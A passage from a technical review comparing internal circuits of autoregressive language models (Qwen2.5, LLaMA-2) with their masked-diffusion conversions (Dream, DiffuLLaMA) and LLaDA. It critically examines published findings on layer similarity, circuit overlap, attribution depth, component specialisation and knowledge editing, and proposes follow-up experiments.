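The output needs more care. LLaDA predicts a hidden token at the token's own position, while Dream and DiffuLLaMA keep the autoregressive convention of predicting it one position earlier, known as the shift. If h_i is the residual stream at position i after the last layer and W is the output matrix, then

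$$\text{LLaDA: } p(x_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i) \qquad\qquad \text{Dream: } p(x_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_{i-1})$$

In the word-reversal example, Dream would predict the first answer word at the arrow, the second at the first mask, and so on. This shift lets the old autoregressive circuits keep producing their outputs at the same positions. At the first denoising step, only the first answer word is predicted at a position with a visible token.

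Developers can also drop the shift, as *BYOD* (2026) does by training converted models to predict each token at its own position. It freezes all the original weights and trains only small added matrices, which takes a single GPU. *Don't Retrain, Align* keeps the shift and uses the original model as a fixed teacher for the converted one. How much of the original model survives may therefore depend on the conversion method, and findings about Dream may not hold for every converted model.

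### Layer by layer, Dream still resembles Qwen

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to measure how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream, where 1 means no change. In LLaDA, layers 1 to 13 all scored above 0.95. Qwen2.5 and Dream had no such plateau, and their scores stayed close to each other across all layers.

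They then skipped the layers that changed the vector least. LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K score with six of its 32 layers skipped, while Qwen kept 82% with two of its 28 skipped and 42% with four. Dream was in between. With two layers skipped, it kept about 78% of its performance averaged over several benchmarks, compared with about 63% for Qwen. So masked training made Dream somewhat more tolerant of skipped layers, even though its similarity curve hardly changed.

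Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, compared every pair of layers. The patterns for Dream and Qwen looked almost identical, and they attribute this to Dream's weights having stayed close to Qwen's. LLaDA's early layers were nearly identical to one another. Much of this similarity came from one coordinate of the residual stream, which was up to five times as large as the next-largest outlier and stayed large at every position.

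One large coordinate can make very different vectors look alike. Suppose two layers share a coordinate of size 10, and the rest of each vector has size 3 but points in an unrelated direction. Their cosine similarity is still 100/109, or 0.92. When Conzelmann and colleagues left LLaDA's large coordinate out of the calculation, its layers looked less alike, though still more alike than those of Llama 3.1. Setting the coordinate to zero also cut LLaDA's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K from 83% to zero, while removing the largest coordinate in Llama 3.1 lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

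One experiment tested whether masked training causes the redundancy by comparing two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in training objective. On average, the first four layers were more similar to one another in the masked model than in the autoregressive one (0.877 versus 0.818), while the last four were less similar (0.787 versus 0.829). The small masked model developed this pattern after 100 billion tokens, but Dream did not after 580 billion, so the starting weights seem to matter more than the amount of masked training. The comparison with Dream is imperfect because Dream is much larger and the small model never developed the giant coordinate.

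These measurements show how much each layer changes the vector, but not what information it adds. Two networks could have the same similarity curve and still solve a task using different heads, so finding which circuits survive requires comparing individual connections.

### The same four tasks before and after conversion

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares Qwen2.5 with Dream and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA. The four tasks are:

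- **Names** (indirect-object identification): name the recipient of an object, as in the previous section's sentence about John and Mary.
- **Years**: continue a sentence about a film released in 1975 with a later year.
- **Infilling**: restore a missing phrase using the text on both sides.
- **Countdown**: combine given numbers to reach a target.

For each task, Kong and colleagues made a second version of the prompt that kept the masks the same but changed the right answer, for example by altering the names or adding 1 to the Countdown target. In each model, they then found the 1,000 connections with the highest attribution scores, using the method described in the previous section. They used only problems that both models in a pair solved.

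Two numbers summarise each comparison. If A and B are the sets of connections kept in the two models, and A_l is the total attribution in layer l, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad\qquad \text{centre} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

An overlap of 0.193 means that the models share about 324 of their 1,000 connections, since 324/(2,000 − 324) = 0.193. The table also gives the overlap in the 100 most important heads and MLPs, converted to a count the same way.

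| Task | Models | Overlap | Shared connections, of 1,000 | Shared heads and MLPs, of 100 | Centre before | Centre after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 19 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 22 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Years | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 68 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Years | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 21 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 60 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
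| Infilling | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 22 | 13.1 | 3.9 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 17 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 15 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves circuits for tasks that need only the text before the answer, such as the name and year tasks. For tasks that depend on the whole sequence, such as infilling and Countdown, they conclude that conversion reorganises the computation and moves it to earlier layers.

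The paper's best evidence for preservation is an ablation on the name task. Removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing equally many random unshared connections left it at 92.4%. The shared connections are therefore important to the task rather than unused leftovers from Qwen. The strength of this result depends on where the random connections came from. Most connections in a large network do little, so random ones from the whole network would be a weaker control than random ones from Dream's top 1,000.

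### Does the split between tasks hold?

Overlap doesn't follow the proposed split. In Dream, overlap is 0.225 for infilling and 0.193 for the name task. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but under the proposed split infilling should be clearly lower. DiffuLLaMA has little overlap with LLaMA-2 on any task. By a rough count, Qwen has at least 400,000 possible connections, so two random selections of 1,000 would share only two or three. Even the lowest figures in the table are above chance, but 162 shared connections out of 1,000 on the name task means that little of the circuit survives.

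The overlap between Qwen's and Dream's top 100 heads and MLPs is even harder to reconcile with the claim. The models share 19 on the name task, where the circuit is supposed to survive, and 17 on Countdown, where it is supposed to disappear. They share 60 or more on each of the other two tasks.

Overlap also depends on the procedure, which can matter more than the differences between tasks. When Kong and colleagues used a harder corruption of the name prompts, swapping the roles of the two names, they measured an overlap of 0.390, higher than any figure in the table. When they ran the year task for four steps instead of two, its overlap in Dream fell from 0.290 to 0.168.

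The appendix raises a further problem. For two of the tasks, it lists 30 top connections for each model, and the counts below come from comparing these lists. The last column shows the range of overlaps that Kong and colleagues report when they keep between 50 and 1,000 connections.

| Models | Task | Shared, of the 30 listed | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Dream | Names | 3 | 0.193–0.227 |
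| Qwen, Dream | Countdown | 12 | 0.008–0.041 |
| LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | Names | 20 | 0.088–0.123 |
| LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | Countdown | 3 | 0.010–0.032 |

If the lists show the 30 strongest connections, the 20 shared ones would make the top-50 overlap at least 0.25, but the reported overlap never exceeds 0.123. The 12 shared connections on Countdown would also put the overlap above the reported range. The lists may come from a different run. As printed, they suggest that DiffuLLaMA kept much of LLaMA-2's name circuit and that Dream kept more of Qwen's strongest connections on Countdown than on the name task.

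The lists also contain different kinds of connection. On the name task, 18 of Qwen's 30 connections run from an attention head straight to the output, and only one runs between MLPs. In Dream, three run from a head straight to the output and 19 run between MLPs. Dream's attribution stayed in the middle and late layers on this task, so its centre hardly moved, but the model may now find the name very differently.

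### Why attribution moves to earlier layers

The change in depth fits the proposed split much better than overlap does. In both pairs, the centre moves slightly later on the name task, a few layers earlier on the year task, and nine to twelve layers earlier on infilling and Countdown. These shifts persisted when Kong and colleagues resampled the prompts and when they kept fewer connections.

To decide which tasks depend on the whole sequence, they measured how much the later text helps to predict an answer token:

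$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid \text{earlier tokens}) - H(x_t \mid \text{all other tokens})$$

H is the uncertainty of the model's prediction, and tasks with a positive ΔH are in the "global" group. Kong and colleagues calculated ΔH with Dream, one of the models under study. Calculating it with LLaDA gave the same grouping, so the grouping doesn't depend on Dream alone.

However, grouping the tasks by ΔH partly groups them by answer length. In the name task, the answer is one token at the end of the text, so no later text can help predict it, and ΔH must be zero whatever circuit the model uses. In longer answers, each token has more neighbours that can help predict it. Longer answers also needed more denoising steps, and the study averages its circuits over those steps.

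Answer length could explain the depth pattern because of the shift. When the answer follows visible text, Dream predicts the first answer token at the position of the visible token before it. On the first step, it predicts all the other answer tokens at masked positions. The table uses Dream's token counts, which differ slightly from DiffuLLaMA's.

| Task | Answer tokens | Predicted at a mask on the first step | Change in centre, Dream | Change in centre, DiffuLLaMA |
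|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1 | 0 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| Years | 2 | 1 | −4.3 | −5.6 |
| Infilling | 3 | 2 | −9.9 | −9.2 |
| Countdown | 12 | 11 | −11.7 | −11.8 |

The centre of attribution shifts to earlier layers as the model makes more predictions at masks. Early layers have to bring in information about a mask's surroundings, as the neighbour heads in Catruna and Radoi's small models do. Early attribution in Dream might therefore come from filling in the masks rather than planning a whole answer.

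A converted model without the shift, such as one made with *BYOD*, could distinguish between the two explanations, because it predicts even the single answer token of the name task at a mask. If masks cause the move to earlier layers, the centre should move on the name task too. If the move comes from needing to use the whole sequence, the centre should stay where it is on that task.

An inconsistency in the infilling results weakens both explanations. Dream's centre on infilling is at layer 3.8 with three denoising steps in the main results, but a separate check on the number of steps puts it at 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four. Kong and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the centre were at 10.6, it would have moved only about three layers on infilling, less than on the year task, and Countdown would be the only task with a large shift in Dream.

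The centre can also fall among layers with little attribution. If 80% of the attribution is in layer 0 and 20% is in layer 24, the centre is at layer 4.8, which is Dream's figure for Countdown. Dream's 30 Countdown connections listed in the appendix have a somewhat similar split, with 14 in the first two layers and 16 in layer 21 or later.

Some layers in between also matter. Setting selected components in layers 2 to 8 to zero caused the large drop in Countdown accuracy described in the section on attention. But Kong and colleagues did not report a matching ablation in Qwen, which may depend on its early layers just as much. The accuracy before ablation, 91.2%, is also puzzling because it matches neither the 47.7% Dream scored on the full Countdown set nor the 100% expected on the problems used to find circuits.

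Comparing circuits only on problems that both models solved leaves out much of what conversion added. Qwen solved 23.6% of the 2,500 Countdown problems, and Dream solved 507 of those same problems. Dream must also have solved nearly 700 that Qwen got wrong, which is more than half of Dream's total. If Dream uses a new method for these problems, the circuit comparison would not show it.

### Early layers in LLaDA and Dream

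Early layers seem to be redundant in LLaDA but especially important in Dream. These findings conflict less than they appear to because they concern different models. Conzelmann and colleagues found the collapse in LLaDA and ruled it out for Dream. Nobody appears to have calculated a centre of attribution for LLaDA, and Kong and colleagues list models trained from scratch as future work.

Removing one layer can also change little because other layers do overlapping work, even though removing all of them would destroy the behaviour. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that no single MLP in LLaDA's early layers accounted for more than about 3% of a recalled fact, but restoring eight of them together recovered most of it.

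Compression experiments are consistent with this. Conzelmann and colleagues removed half of the weights in LLaDA and Llama 3.1, taking more from either the early or the late layers. LLaDA did 8.4% better when they took more from the early layers, and Llama did 8.4% worse. LLaDA's early layers can therefore lose many of their weights and still work, though the model may still need the layers themselves. This evidence makes it risky to assume that an early-layer circuit found in Dream has a counterpart in LLaDA.

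### From specialised to diffuse components

Conversion may also change how a model divides a task among its heads and MLPs. Kong and colleagues applied a logit lens to the output of individual heads and MLPs to score every token in the vocabulary. On the name task, a head in Qwen's layer 27 gave its highest scores to "Dan", and one in layer 23 to "Ben". The examples they print from Dream are MLPs whose top tokens were "Browser" and "Kremlin".

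Specialisation is measured by the gap between a component's two highest scores. A gap of 3.11 makes the top token about 22 times as likely as the next, and a gap of 0.09 about 1.1 times as likely. The table gives medians over the top 100 components for the name task and means for the others.

| Model | Names | Years | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.12 | 3.11 | 3.05 |
| Dream | not reported | 0.09 | 0.04 |
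| LLaMA-2 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| DiffuLLaMA | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that autoregressive models rely on a few specialised components, while converted models spread the work over many. Qwen and Dream differ greatly in this respect. But on the year and infilling tasks, LLaMA-2 already spread the work over many components before conversion, and its gaps are much closer to DiffuLLaMA's than to Qwen's. The evidence for the general conclusion on these two tasks therefore comes almost entirely from Qwen and Dream.

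The gap also depends on the size of a component's output. If the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the gap is 0.5. Multiplying the output by four raises the scores to 8 and 6 and the gap to 2, but the token ranking stays the same. Qwen's components may therefore seem more specialised partly because their output vectors are larger.

Another measure supports the claim better in both pairs, though it too depends on output size. Kong and colleagues took each component's ten highest-scoring tokens on the name task and compared the scores of personal names with those of other words. The typical advantage for names fell from 0.90 in Qwen to 0.31 in Dream, and from 0.89 in LLaMA-2 to 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA. Names appeared more often among the top tokens in the converted models, but their scores were closer to those of other words.

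Two heads in DiffuLLaMA seem to have partly survived conversion, keeping their preference for names but losing much of their influence. Head 21 in layer 26 has "Marian" as its top token in both LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, and head 20 in layer 23 has "Sarah" in both. But the probability of "Sarah" fell from 0.4% in LLaMA-2 to 0.04% in DiffuLLaMA.

Kong and colleagues also used another language model to label what activates individual coordinates in the early layers. They found fewer large, task-specific groups in DiffuLLaMA than in LLaMA-2. These labels deserve little weight, because the most common one for DiffuLLaMA on Countdown, an arithmetic task, was "synonyms for happiness or joy".

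Ablation would be a more direct test. If the work is spread across many heads, removing the most important one should hurt Dream less than Qwen, and the damage should build up gradually as more heads are removed. Ablation would also avoid the problem of output size, because it measures the effect on the answer.

### Where facts sit in both kinds of model

Work on stored facts gives independent evidence about location, though it concerns knowledge in the weights rather than in the prompt. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo used the tracing method described earlier to compare Dream with Qwen2.5 and LLaDA with Llama 3. In all four models, the important early site was the MLPs of the early to middle layers at the last token of the name.

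LLaDA has the same site even though it was not converted from an autoregressive model, so autoregressive and masked training seem to produce it independently. To show that Dream inherited a circuit from Qwen, a researcher would therefore have to show that LLaDA lacks it, in addition to finding it at the same location in Dream and Qwen.

One candidate is the early attention effect that Park and Jo found in Qwen and Dream but not in LLaDA. They see it as a trace of Dream's origins. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* found such an effect in LLaDA, but that paper masked the name instead of adding noise to it. Whether the effect distinguishes Dream from LLaDA thus depends on how the experimenter corrupts the name.

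The restored values also had a weaker and more spread-out effect in the masked models. Facts that a model is sure of tend to give sharper results, but the difference remained when Park and Jo compared only facts on which the paired models were about equally confident. This fits the finding that converted models have more diffuse components, but LLaDA, which was not converted, shows the same effect, so masked training is a more likely cause than conversion.

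The same site may hold different information after conversion. In "Lionel Messi plays for", the causal mask prevents Qwen's vectors at "Messi" from containing information about "plays for". In LLaDA, the first attention layer adds that information, as an earlier section described. Dream could have learned to do this during conversion, but the experiment that restricted attention to particular words covered only LLaDA. Running it on Qwen and Dream would show whether an old lookup circuit now uses this information too.

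Editing experiments suggest that Dream can at least support looking up facts in a new direction. *Factual Access States* changed facts by rewriting weights in the early MLPs, then gave the object of each fact and asked for the subject. Dream's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 83.6% and LLaDA's from 22.4% to 63.2%, while published methods for autoregressive models gained less than three points. Most of the improvement came only when the edit explicitly included the reverse direction, so open attention makes reverse lookup possible but doesn't create it automatically.

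Much can change even when the location stays the same, as tests with longer answers show. Park and Jo rewrote the weights at the shared site to make each model give a new answer, then varied its length. The table shows the share of successful edits.

| Tokens in the new answer | Qwen | Dream | Llama 3 | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
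| 3 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

The editing method had optimised each change with the whole answer masked, but during generation the model also predicts from partly filled answers. In LLaDA, revealing one correct token made at least one remaining prediction wrong in 33 to 53% of the cases that had been right at the start. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the optimisation, success on four-token answers rose from 0.34 to 0.80 in Dream and from 0.27 to 0.73 in LLaDA.

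The same could happen with circuits that use the prompt. A head that Dream inherited from Qwen might find the right word when the whole answer is masked but contribute less once part of the answer is visible. Researchers looking for surviving circuits therefore need to test them at several stages of generation, even when a circuit's location in the network is unchanged.

### Induction and few-shot learning before and after conversion

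As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of induction heads or few-shot circuits in the same model before and after conversion. None of Kong and colleagues' four tasks uses demonstrations. The name task comes closest to in-context learning because the answer appears in the prompt, but the model only has to choose between two names.

Four observations are consistent with Dream having kept some of Qwen's in-context circuits: its few-shot scores, its preference for demonstrations to the left of the mask, its resistance to extra masks, and its position-based attention sinks. None of them identifies a specific head that has the same function in both models.

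A good first experiment would be the repeated-token test, which finds the induction heads in Qwen and then ablates the same heads in Dream. In the pattern A B ... A □, the shift means the model predicts □ from the second A, so Qwen's circuit could search from there unchanged. If the second A is also masked, the model predicts from a mask instead, and first has to infer from the surrounding text what belongs there.

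If ablating Qwen's induction heads impairs Dream's copying only when the second A is visible, the old circuit has survived and a different one handles the masked case. If it impairs copying in both cases, Dream has probably extended the old heads. If it impairs copying in neither, conversion has moved copying to other components. Copying from later text would be a useful comparison because Qwen's causal mask makes it impossible, so Dream must have learned it during conversion, whether with new heads or old ones.

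The next experiment would use demonstrations with arbitrary labels, so that the model has to learn the mapping from the prompt. The experimenter could find the heads that carry the labels in Qwen and test them in Dream, first with one-token answers and then with longer ones. A one-token answer takes a single denoising step, which makes the comparison with Qwen straightforward. An early ablation can also change which tokens the sampler commits when the answer is longer.

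These comparisons need a baseline for how much circuits change in ordinary further training. Dream differs from Qwen in attention, objective, training data and number of training steps, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. Training Qwen further on the same text with its original objective would show how much overlap is lost even when training doesn't use masks. Making Qwen's attention bidirectional without further training would show how much of the change comes from the attention alone.

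The second comparison would be especially easy with models that keep their original weights frozen. With a BYOD model, an experimenter could recover the original network by switching off the added matrices and restoring the causal mask. Running the same few-shot prompts with each change alone, and then with both, would show whether an induction head stops working because it can now attend to later text or because the rest of the network no longer depends on it after training.
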